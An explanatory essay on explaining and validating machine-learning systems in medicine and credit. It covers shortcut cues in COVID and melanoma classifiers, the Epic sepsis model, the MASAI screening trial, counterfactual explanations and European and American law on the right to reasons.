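Early in the pandemic, several research groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many of the groups had taken their COVID images from one source and the rest from another, so any systematic difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks in the same way to find out what they learn from such data (*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, 2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2021). Their first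 dataset combined 408 COVID images from scientific publications and websites with 112,120 images without COVID from a single American hospital. Their second took both kinds from the Valencia region of Spain, with 1,596 COVID images and 96,270 others.

The networks reached an AUC above 0.99 on held-out images from the dataset they had trained on, but only 0.76 or 0.70 on the other dataset, depending on which they had trained on. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, so they lost about half of their advantage over guessing. The researchers checked whether the models' complexity or the labeling explained the drop. Simpler models lost as much, and so did the original design when an X-ray counted as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease.

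External validation had already revealed a problem, so the researchers used explanations to find out which cues were responsible. They first made heatmaps with a method called Expected Gradients, which gradually blends ordinary X-rays into the one under study and adds up each pixel's effect on the output along the way. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also often highlighted the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, arrows, image corners, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart.

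Next, the researchers trained a generative adversarial network, in which one part alters images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The network learned to make an X-ray without COVID look like one with it, and the reverse. It made the lungs cloudier or clearer, which matches what radiologists look for, but it also added or removed side markers and changed the brightness of the borders. These changes reflect differences between the two sets of images, but a classifier may not rely on all of them. The researchers therefore ran the altered images through their classifiers and found that the alterations reliably changed the classifiers' outputs.

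Finally, they edited individual X-rays by hand. The odds below follow from the log odds they published.

| Edit | Model's odds of COVID before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Negative image gets a side marker from a positive image | 1 to 1,000,000 | about even |
| Positive image gets a side marker from a negative image | 22,000 to 1 | 79 to 1 |
| Shoulders in a negative image moved to the top corners | 1 to 76,000 | 1 to 120 |

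As a control, the researchers made 1,000 random changes of the same size to each image. For the first and third edits, only four of these raised the odds more than the real edit did. For the second, none lowered them more. The marker alone moved the model's prediction for one patient from almost certainly negative to about even odds, although in the other two cases the model's answer would have stayed the same.

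Of these cues, only the cloudiness of the lungs is sound. The markers, arrows and borders reflect how a hospital produces and labels its images, and the position of the shoulders reflects how the patient stood.

A model can rely on some unsound cues and still pass external validation. A network can recognise a patient's sex, or whether the X-ray beam came from the front or the back, just as well in a new hospital. If one sex has more COVID in both hospitals, a model could use sex as a cue without losing accuracy. DeGrave and colleagues infer that genuine signs of disease account for only a minority of their networks' performance, but they did not measure how much each cue contributed.

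The audit seems to have come before such models could do much harm. DeGrave told the Allen School (2021), his computer science school at the University of Washington, that clinical use of them was probably rare or nonexistent. At least one had reached several hospitals, perhaps only for research. Janizek warned that a system might appear to work well on a few X-rays and reveal its problems only over many. Samek and Müller had suggested that a single image can be enough in an extreme case, such as the copyright tag. The number of images needed probably depends on the cue. A heatmap centred on a copyright tag plainly reveals a fault, but one that covers the lungs, the diaphragm and a corner is harder to judge until the corner shows up in image after image.

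### Skin lesions

Melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, can look much like a harmless mole. In *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023) examined five classifiers designed to tell melanomas from such lookalikes. The researchers used both ordinary photographs and images taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument for examining skin.

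Researchers used counterfactual images, altered versions of a picture that make a classifier change its answer. A generative model might take an image of a mole that the classifier considers harmless and alter it until the classifier predicts melanoma. Dermatologists then compared the two versions and described the differences in medical terms. A heatmap could only have shown them where to look, but with a pair of images they could see what had changed, such as darker pigment or a different tint across the whole picture.

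The classifiers used some of the same cues as dermatologists, notably the pattern of pigment within the lesion. They also used the colour balance of the photograph and the texture of the surrounding skin, which the researchers considered undesirable. Colour balance is clearly an unsound cue, because it depends on the camera and the lighting. Skin texture, like asthma in the pneumonia records, is more debatable, since sun damage roughens the skin and also raises the risk of melanoma.

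According to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, the researchers say audits like this would give developers a chance to correct such problems. But the generative model may change several things in an image at once, and someone comparing the pictures can't tell which change altered the classifier's answer.

The images must also look real enough for a doctor to judge. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, a 2025 study from Tübingen, tested this for retinal images made with a diffusion model, a newer kind of image generator. The model could make an image of a healthy retina look diseased by adding typical lesions while keeping the patient's blood vessels and optic disc the same. Ophthalmologists and AI researchers took part in the evaluation, and experts found the images realistic. An examiner could use such a tool to search a clinical product for shortcuts, though the study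 did not do this.

### From a suspicion to a test

The argument for post hoc explanations is strongest when they lead to a test like the image edits that ended the copyright-tag study and the X-ray audit. The explanation suggests a cue, an expert judges whether the cue makes sense, and an edit shows whether the model depends on it. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023) describes a similar role for explanations, in which teams of experts use generated images to form hypotheses about which visual signals are associated with a diagnosis.

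Even if the edit provides the proof, investigators need the explanation to know which edit to try. Lapuschkin and colleagues argue that nobody can test every possible variation of an image. Hardly anyone would have thought to put a copyright tag on a sports car without the heatmap.

Edits can also mislead because, as Li and colleagues point out, an altered image may be unlike anything in the training data, and the output may then change sharply even if the altered part was unimportant. The random patches in the X-ray audit guard against this, because they disturb the image as well. The sports car test had no such control, though the output did move towards "horse", the class that the heatmaps had linked to the tag.

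All this takes time and skill. DeGrave and Janizek were both training as doctors while completing doctorates in computer science, and few hospitals can spare anyone with that background. A later section covers whether a busy doctor would notice a wrong cue on a heatmap.

Even for experts, a heatmap with no obvious fault is weak evidence that a model is sound. In *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, Bassi and Attux applied LRP to another network for COVID X-rays. The areas LRP marked as relevant matched those that radiologists consider important, but the researchers still found signs of dataset bias.

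## The case for testing results instead of reasoning

Advocates of readable models and of post hoc explanations agree that someone should look at the cues a model uses. Other researchers would rather measure what happens when people use the model. In their view, a hospital should adopt a model that does better than the alternatives in careful tests, even if no one can explain it.

### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

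The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors have long relied on results they couldn't explain. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They had used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century and still weren't sure why it helped. Their own judgement can be just as opaque. When a patient is older or sicker than the people in the trials, a doctor has to estimate how well a treatment will work, and may be unable to explain the estimate.

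Treatments with plausible explanations behind them have also harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return, until a series of trials proved them wrong. In a trial of people at high risk of lung cancer, those who took beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A had more cancer and died more often than the comparison group, so researchers stopped the trial early.

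These cases count against the premise that domain experts can tell sound cues from unsound ones. A surgeon of the mastectomy era would have seen nothing wrong with a model that favoured the more drastic operation. And if a hospital chooses a less accurate tool because people can understand it, some patients will go undiagnosed. London argues that a blanket preference for simple models leads to deaths unless some other benefit to patients makes up for the lost accuracy. The harm depends on how much accuracy is lost, which is often very little for tabular data.

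London accepts, as Caruana does, that the pneumonia model was right about deaths under normal care. He concludes that hospitals should restrict what they use such a model for, but that people don't need to be able to read it. He would treat a model like a drug, which regulators approve only for particular uses. But someone has to notice that a model suited to forecasting deaths should not be used to decide admissions, and in the 1990s the researchers noticed because they could read a rule about asthma.

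The comparison with drugs has another weakness. Aspirin works by much the same chemistry in every hospital, whereas a model may depend on how one hospital labels its X-rays. A model's good results in one hospital are therefore weaker evidence that it will work in another. London accepts that models need testing in varied settings, then in trials against standard care, and again after release. He also limits his argument to fields where people understand causes poorly. Structural engineers can explain why a bridge will carry its load, and he thinks it is reasonable to expect that explanation from them.

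### Trusting a reliable method

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend a general account of trust called computational reliabilism. On this account, doctors are justified in believing a system's result if it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time. If a program calculates chemotherapy doses, for example, the doctor doesn't need to follow the calculation, but does need evidence that the program is reliable. This could come from comparing its outputs with known answers and experimental data, from checking that the results aren't a quirk of the model, from the record of earlier successes and failures, and from expert judgement.

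Durán and Jongsma doubt that a post hoc explanation can provide the same assurance. The program that produces the explanation may be opaque too, so people need a reason to trust it, and a third program would raise the same problem. Their objection doesn't apply to a three-rule list, which needs no second program, or to the image edits in the COVID audit, which tested a suspected cue directly. They also accept that insight into a model's workings can add to the evidence that it is reliable.

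People who believe a result can also disagree about what to do. If a reliable system predicts that a premature baby will develop sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, one doctor may give antibiotics at once, while another may wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects.

Reliability has to be measured rather than inferred from reputation. In a footnote, Durán and Jongsma describe COMPAS as highly accurate, although its predictions were correct in only about two-thirds of the Broward County cases.

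Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in 2021 that current explanations give false reassurance about single cases, and that rigorous testing is a more direct route to safe systems. Babic and colleagues, quoted in Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, say such explanations give people "ersatz understanding". Researchers who studied heatmaps for medical images concluded that the maps were not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions, according to Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to demystify black box AI not ready for prime time*. These criticisms mostly concern a doctor deciding about one patient. A designer who sorts thousands of heatmaps and then edits the images, as in the copyright-tag study, depends much less on any single heatmap.

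### Five kinds of test

Researchers can test a system in several ways, and tests that more closely resemble real use generally cost more. In silent running, the system produces outputs for current patients, but staff don't see those outputs.

| Test | Problems it can expose | Problems it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out data | A model that has memorised its training cases | Any shortcut in the shared source, such as a copyright tag |
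| External validation | A cue peculiar to one source, such as a hospital's X-ray markers | A cue that many hospitals share, such as better survival among asthmatics |
| Silent running | A cue that is missing, or arrives too late, in live records | Harm that begins only when staff act on the output |
| Randomised trial | Overall harm from any cue, even one nobody suspects | Harm to a small group, and which cue caused it |
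| Monitoring after release | Cues that stop working, and harms too rare for a trial | Harm that makes the model's own predictions come true |

The pneumonia model would have passed silent running too, because hospitals would have gone on sending asthmatics to intensive care.

### An X-ray network at a new hospital

Outside testing alone revealed a well-known fault in a neural network trained to detect pneumonia. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health, Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained the model on images from the first two sources. It reached an AUC of 0.931 on held-out images from those sources, but only 0.815 on the images from Indiana.

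Much of the higher score came from differences between the hospitals. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images and 1.2% of the NIH's. In the combined data, Mount Sinai supplied 91% of the images with pneumonia, while the NIH supplied 80% of those without. Ranking the images by hospital alone, with every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, gave an AUC of 0.861. When the researchers tested the network on each hospital separately, so that knowing the hospital could not help, it scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH.

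They then varied the strength of the shortcut. Each new dataset had 10,000 patients from each of the two hospitals and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, but a different split of pneumonia cases between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai and the NIH | AUC on held-out images | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% and 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

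As the hospital predicted the diagnosis more accurately, the network's score rose on familiar data and fell on data from Indiana. Anyone choosing among these three networks by their held-out scores would have picked the worst one for a new hospital.

None of this required an explanation method. Zech and colleagues did make heatmaps, but for a different network, which they had trained to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from. It was right for over 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images, and the maps highlighted a metal token that technicians place near the corner of the X-ray. The maps suggested how a network could tell the hospitals apart, but the tests had already shown that doing so was a problem.

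External validation can also miss faults. Networks trained at only one of the two hospitals did significantly worse at the other, but not significantly worse in Indiana, where only 39 images showed pneumonia. With so few cases, a moderate drop is hard to distinguish from chance. Zech and colleagues also warn about shortcuts that exist everywhere. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so a network may learn to detect the tube. It could do well at every hospital whose images include treated patients, but miss collapsed lungs in untreated patients in the emergency department.

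### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, which makes patient-record software, released a model in 2018 to warn hospital staff about sepsis. The model was a form of logistic regression, which people can read in principle, but it was proprietary. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of Epic's sepsis prediction model on almost 40,000 hospital stays, leaving out scores that came after a clinician had intervened. The model's AUC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. According to Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the model raised an alert for nearly one in five patients, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one case.

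One likely reason is that the model used antibiotics as a predictor, and doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection. An alert based on that order may be correct, but it comes too late to be much use. *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (University of Michigan, 2024) reports that researchers suspected other data in the record also reflected what clinicians already thought.

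Testing the Epic sepsis model at one hospital was a poor guide to how well it worked at another. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports external AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

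Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It combines many decision trees, so it is harder to follow than the first, and each hospital can adjust it using its own past records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The new version produced the alerts while the old one ran in the background.

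| Result across the four health systems | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis, with the threshold set to catch 60% of cases | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The model that was harder to interpret did better at every site, which supports London's argument. But *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that its inputs include the medicines and procedures patients receive, so it could still have relied on doctors' suspicions. Wong and colleagues repeated the test using only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. The AUC fell by at most 0.03 at any site. This let them test for a particular shortcut without examining the model's inner workings, though they had to suspect the shortcut first.

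Most of the new version's alerts are still false. On Epic's advice, the study excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in the first hour without a blood count. They made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. The study measured predictions, so it can't show whether the alerts helped patients. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan test, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first version.

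### The Swedish breast-screening trial

The MASAI trial compared what happened to women in Sweden after breast screening with and without AI support. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two equal groups, according to HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026). *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results.

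In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. In the other, a neural network called Transpara first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

The trial's main measure was the number of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. This number will be higher if a system wrongly clears women who have cancer.

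| Result | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Cancers found at screening per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* also reports that AI support reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. The trial met its aim of showing that AI support was no worse. The fall in interval cancers was not statistically significant, but the rise in sensitivity was.

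This is strong evidence for judging systems by results, because the MASAI trial counted missed cancers regardless of which cues the network had used. If the network had learned to give low scores to images from one type of machine, the extra missed cancers would have worsened its results. But radiologists read every mammogram in the trial and could see the areas the network had marked, so the results provide little evidence of how safe the network would be without radiologists.

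### Rare harms, changing systems and unusual patients

Such trials are uncommon. At the start of 2026, MASAI was the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening to have reported results, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*. Trials are harder to run outside medicine. A bank doesn't find out whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, so a fair test would require it to lend to some of them.

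Even large trials can miss rare harms. MASAI's interval cancer rates correspond to about 82 women in one group and 93 in the other, a difference of 11 in a trial of more than 100,000. If a model seriously harms one patient in 10,000, researchers would have to test it on about 30,000 patients to have a 95% chance of seeing the harm at least once. They would need many more to show that the model had caused it.

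The system may also have changed by the time a trial ends. MASAI tested version 1.7 of Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares it with version 2.1, which gave the top score to 93.5% of cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. Both versions gave the top score to about 45% of interval cancers. The new version may well be better, but it would send a different set of women to a second radiologist, and no one in MASAI was screened that way. Monitoring can catch some changes for the worse, but in the radiotherapy example from van Amsterdam and colleagues, accuracy did not fall even though patients died sooner.

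A good average can also hide harm to a subgroup. Suppose researchers run a trial of the invented pneumonia model with 2,000 patients in each group, 100 of them asthmatic. Under usual care, 5 asthmatics and 209 other patients die, 214 in all. When the model decides admissions, 20 asthmatics and 209 other patients die, 229 in all. Chance would often produce a difference of 15 deaths between groups this size. If the model also saved 15 other patients by freeing intensive care beds, the totals would be identical.

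Researchers could find the problem by counting asthmatics separately. In the MASAI trial, the gain in sensitivity was consistent across age groups and levels of breast density, according to epocrates. But someone has to choose the groups, and with enough of them, a few will look harmed by chance. In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) argue that clinical validation alone can't prevent people from losing control of these systems, and that explanations can help. With an explanation, a doctor could see that asthma had lowered the model's estimate of a patient's risk, and keep the patient in hospital however well the model performed on average.

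## The case that people affected by a decision are owed reasons

A trial can show that a system does well on average, but a woman whose bank refuses her a loan wants to know whether it was right to refuse her. In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that people like her are owed an explanation because of their interest in "informed self-advocacy", the ability to look after themselves when dealing with an institution that has power over them. They need explanations to get errors corrected and to contest unfair decisions. They also need to know how an institution decides so that they can plan, for example by paying off a debt before applying for a mortgage.

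One of Vredenburgh's examples is Kyle Behm, an American whose applications for low-skilled service jobs failed because of his results on personality tests. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, describe the discrimination lawsuit that followed, based on the claim that the tests had no bearing on the work and led employers to reject people with certain mental health conditions. Behm had bipolar disorder, and reports from earlier jobs indicated that it had not affected his performance. But those reports would have been no use to him if he hadn't known that the tests were the problem.

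Under this argument, the people affected by a decision help check it, and experts can't fully replace them. An engineer who reads a bank's entire model won't notice that one applicant's file contains somebody else's debt, but the applicant would, just as Glenn Rodriguez spotted the mistake on his COMPAS form.

A person doesn't need to understand the whole model to contest a single decision. In Huang and Grote's view, she needs only enough evidence of a serious possibility of error to trigger a review. They leave it to experts to judge whether the model is reliable enough to use.

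### Rules that people can follow but that make no sense

In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018), Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas distinguish two complaints about models. A model is inscrutable if its rules are too many or too complex for anyone to follow. It is nonintuitive if people can follow a rule but can't see why it should predict anything.

Suppose a lender turns down everyone who applies between two and four in the morning. An applicant could understand this rule perfectly and still not know whether it was reasonable. People who apply at that hour might default more often because many are desperate for money, or the pattern might come from a single wave of fraud years ago. The asthma rule in the pneumonia project was nonintuitive in the same way.

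Interpretable models and post hoc explanations make it easier to see how a system reaches its decisions. To find out whether the system's use of a cue is justified, people usually need information from outside the model. Selbst and Barocas therefore want designers to document what they decided to predict, which data they chose and why.

A cue may be an unacceptable basis for a decision even if it predicts well for an understandable reason. Young men reoffend more often, as the three-rule list implies, but many people would object to keeping someone in prison because of his age. Their objection is about fairness, so measuring accuracy cannot settle it.

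### Human deciders are opaque too

John Zerilli and colleagues, in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), object that critics hold machines to a higher standard than people. A loan officer can't report what happened in her brain when she turned someone down, and she may have thought of her reasons afterwards. People still generally accept an explanation in terms of what she believed and wanted. Zerilli and colleagues argue that an explanation at that level should be enough from a machine too.

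Courts expect a judge to justify a decision by setting out the facts and the law, whatever prompted it. As Górski (2026) observes in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, nobody expects to see the pattern of neurons that fired while the judge was thinking. Polish judges who consult an expert can't simply write that the expert has decided the case. Górski thinks a bank that buys a credit score from an agency should have to meet a similar standard.

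So the fact that human thought is opaque is a reason to require people to justify their decisions publicly, and it does not exempt automated systems from this requirement. A faulty model may also harm more people than a prejudiced loan officer, who harms her own customers, because the model may repeat one mistake across a whole country.

The objection is stronger against anyone who thinks an affected person must see the full calculation. If a judge's written reasons are enough for a defendant, it is hard to see why a borrower needs every weight in a model. But a judge's reasons also influence later decisions, because people expect the judge to apply them in the next case. A bank's letter explaining a score doesn't change how the model scores later applicants.

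### Counterfactual explanations

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed a way to give people useful reasons without showing them the model, in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2018). A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the person's data that would have changed the result. To find one, a program looks for the altered data x′ with the lowest value of

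λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the person's real data, f(x′) is the model's output for the altered data, and y′ is the output the person wanted. The first part is large when f(x′) is far from y′. The second part, d, divides each change by how much that feature typically varies between people, so that a change in income can be compared with a change in years, and then adds up the results. The program raises λ until f(x′) is close enough to y′.

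Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bank approves a loan if an applicant scores at least 56 on this formula:

score = 2 × income + 3 × years at current address − 3 × debts

Income and debts are in thousands of euros. An applicant earns €28,000, has lived at her address for two years and has debts of €4,000 on file. She scores 56 + 6 − 12 = 50, so the bank refuses her. Any one of three changes would give her the six points she lacks. For the last column, assume that income typically varies by €10,000, debts by €4,000 and time at an address by two years.

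| Change | New score | Size of change (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Income rises from €28,000 to €31,000 | 56 | 0.3 |
| Debts fall from €4,000 to €2,000 | 56 | 0.5 |
| Time at address rises from two years to four | 56 | 1.0 |

The change in income is the smallest by this measure, so the bank writes that it would have approved the loan if she had earned €31,000. This explanation is true and easy to understand, but it leaves out a lot.

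She might find it easier to pay off €2,000 than to get a raise, but the letter doesn't mention that option. She might also find a job that pays €31,000 in another city, but if she moves there, her time at her address drops to zero and her score is 62 + 0 − 12 = 50, the same as before. Huang and Grote cite work by Karimi and colleagues on this problem, which arises because the usual methods treat features as independent when changing one often changes another.

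The letter is no help if the data are wrong. Suppose half of the €4,000 belongs to someone else with the same name. With the correct figure, the applicant would have scored 56 and got the loan. She looks for a better-paid job instead of complaining about the error. The letter also doesn't mention that the model counts years at an address, which works against anyone who has recently moved. She therefore can't ask whether the bank should use that factor at all.

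Advice on how to succeed next time is therefore different from grounds for a complaint. An applicant can act on advice about income or debts. To show discrimination, she needs to know whether the decision would have been different if she had been white or a man, even though she can't use that information to improve her next application. She may also need to know what would have happened if several characteristics had been different at once. Huang and Grote describe a model that would still have rejected a job applicant if only her race or only her sex had been different, but would have offered an interview to a white man with the same record. Three such yes-or-no characteristics give seven combinations to test, and ten give 1,023.

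The organisation that made the decision usually chooses which counterfactual to send, and it may prefer one that doesn't embarrass it. Huang and Grote suggest letting people put a limited number of their own questions to the model. The woman in the example could then ask what would have happened with debts of €2,000 and learn that the mistake was why she was refused the loan, but she would have to have already suspected the debt figure was wrong.

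### European credit cases

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. Where it permits such decisions, Article 22 lets people ask for human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Scholars disagreed for years about whether this amounted to a right to explanation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts that in 2017 Goodman and Flaxman argued that it did, while Wachter and colleagues argued that it did not.

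Two judgments of the Court of Justice of the European Union have largely settled the question. The first, in December 2023 (case C-634/21), concerned SCHUFA, a German agency that sells credit scores. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and the bank had made the decision. If the Court had agreed, the customer would have had nobody to ask for an explanation, because the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. But as Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* points out, the Court did not determine how much the agency has to explain.

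The Court took up that question in February 2025 in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), usually known as Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit agency, had rated her creditworthiness too low. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), handing over the algorithm is not enough, and the agency must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied so that she can understand which of her data it used and how. The Court added that it could be appropriate to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result.

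That is close to a counterfactual explanation. Langenbucher, in *Explainable AI as a Component of Building Trust*, also suggests that counterfactuals might help meet the Court's requirements in credit scoring. But a single sentence about income, like the one in the example, would tell the applicant little about which of her data the bank had used. The word "actually" also suggests that an explanation has to be faithful, so a mere imitation of the model might not satisfy the Court.

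Dun & Bradstreet had given the customer neither enough information nor a sufficient reason for withholding it. The Court ruled that a company claiming trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see. National law can't make it a general rule to deny access whenever a trade secret is involved. A company can therefore no longer withhold the information just by calling its formula proprietary, as Northpointe could with COMPAS.

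A commentary on the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment nevertheless calls it a "pyrrhic victory" for people who want to contest decisions, because they don't get in-depth technical information and the balancing procedure is burdensome. The customer may get a readable explanation that she can't check for herself. A regulator with the formula could check it, but only if it has the staff and is willing to look into a €10 contract.

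### The AI Act and the credit directive

Two newer EU laws add rights of their own.

| Provision | When it applies | What the person can ask for |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | A decision with serious effects rests solely on automated processing | Meaningful information about the logic, significance and likely consequences |
| AI Act, Article 86 | An organisation relies on the output of a listed high-risk system, and the person considers that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights | A clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |
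| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | A creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data | A clear explanation of the assessment, a chance to give their view, and a review |

The GDPR's rule covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so companies can argue that it doesn't apply because an employee made the final decision. That argument doesn't work for loans under Article 18(8) of the credit directive, which requires only that automated processing be involved. The article applies from 20 November 2026.

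Article 18(3) of the directive also restricts which cues lenders may use. They must base the assessment on relevant and accurate information about a consumer's income, expenses and other economic circumstances, and that information must be necessary and proportionate. If the applicant in the example learns that the bank counted her years at an address, she can ask what that has to do with her finances. An explanation is much more useful to her when the law also provides a standard for judging the cue.

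Article 86 of the AI Act covers only decisions for which no other EU law provides a right to an explanation. Górski concludes that it therefore doesn't apply to credit scoring, though it could matter for someone whose job application a system has rejected. Article 86 was due to apply from August 2026. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the Act's main duties for listed high-risk systems to December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, but it depends on the Act's definition of a high-risk system, so it is uncertain whether anyone can rely on it before December 2027.

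### Whether explanation methods satisfy these rights

A bank might give a refused borrower an attribution, such as that her age contributed 40% towards the rejection. Górski argues that attributions were designed for engineers looking for faults, and that a bank which passes them on to customers engages in "regulatory fiction", because it complies with the law on paper while telling them nothing they can use. In his research, lawyers were unsure what to make of passages that software had marked as important. Averages can also mislead customers, since income may count most overall while credit history decided one applicant's case.

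Górski wants banks to give customers a justification instead. It would connect the facts of the case to the relevant law and contract terms in an argument that the customer can answer. This would probably be easier to contest. But a bank could write a persuasive justification that had little to do with the cues its model used. If the model relied on the customer's address and the letter discussed only her income, she would not learn what she needed to know. A justification is therefore safe only if someone has checked it against the model. Górski suggests that language models could help draft justifications, supported by expert rules because such models sometimes invent facts. That risk makes the check even more important.

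Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024), in *How should AI decisions be explained?*, derived requirements for explanations from several areas of European law, including data protection and product liability. They found that each area required different properties and that no existing method fully met them. The main weaknesses were that the methods might not describe the model correctly and didn't show well how certain an explanation was. Later research doesn't seem to have solved this problem. According to *The Hollow Explanation* (SmarterArticles, 2026), a 2026 review by Fresz, Dubovitskaya and Marco Huber found that most academic work meant to connect the law with explanation methods fails to do so.

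### The Uber fine

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over automated decisions about its drivers between 2018 and 2022. The authority handled the case because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands, but the complaints came from 171 drivers in France. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French regulator CNIL, Uber's software temporarily blocked drivers' accounts on suspicion of fraud. It also blocked drivers with low customer ratings, sometimes permanently. Blocked drivers could not earn money through the app.

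In *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (Reuters), Sterling reports that Uber's system might flag a driver for suspected fraud if it detected signs that the driver had taken a detour to inflate the fare or had accepted a trip without intending to complete it. Either inference could be wrong for a reason only the driver would know, such as a closed road. The Dutch regulator found that Uber had blocked accounts without human involvement and had not told drivers enough about its automated decisions.

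Uber disputes this. It told Reuters that fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivations. It also called the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, citing 126 drivers it deactivated in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one of the five years and leaves out the fraud suspensions. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, dated October 2026, reports that Uber has stopped the practices and appealed, and that no court has given a final ruling.

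The case shows that regulators will impose large penalties for automated decisions, but it is weaker evidence for a right to detailed reasons, because much of it concerned the lack of a human decision-maker. An employee who confirmed every suspension with a click might have made the process look better without helping the drivers. Privacy International's *Transparency and explainability for algorithmic decisions at work* goes further, recommending that platforms publish a plain-language register of every algorithm that affects workers, with the data each one uses and how much each input counts. A driver could then learn that detours mattered, but she would need an explanation of her own case to find out which trip had caused the trouble.

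### Reasons in American law

The United States has no general right to an explanation, but the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, have long required lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued circulars in 2022 and 2023 saying that using a complex algorithm didn't exempt lenders from this duty. It withdrew the circulars in May 2025, but the Act and Regulation B still impose the duty.

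The official commentary on Regulation B illustrates the distinction that Selbst and Barocas draw. A lender must give the true reason even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with creditworthiness, but doesn't have to explain how or why the factor counted against her. It may simply write "length of residence". The applicant in the loan example would at least learn that the bank had used this cue, but not whether two years was too short or why the bank thought it mattered.

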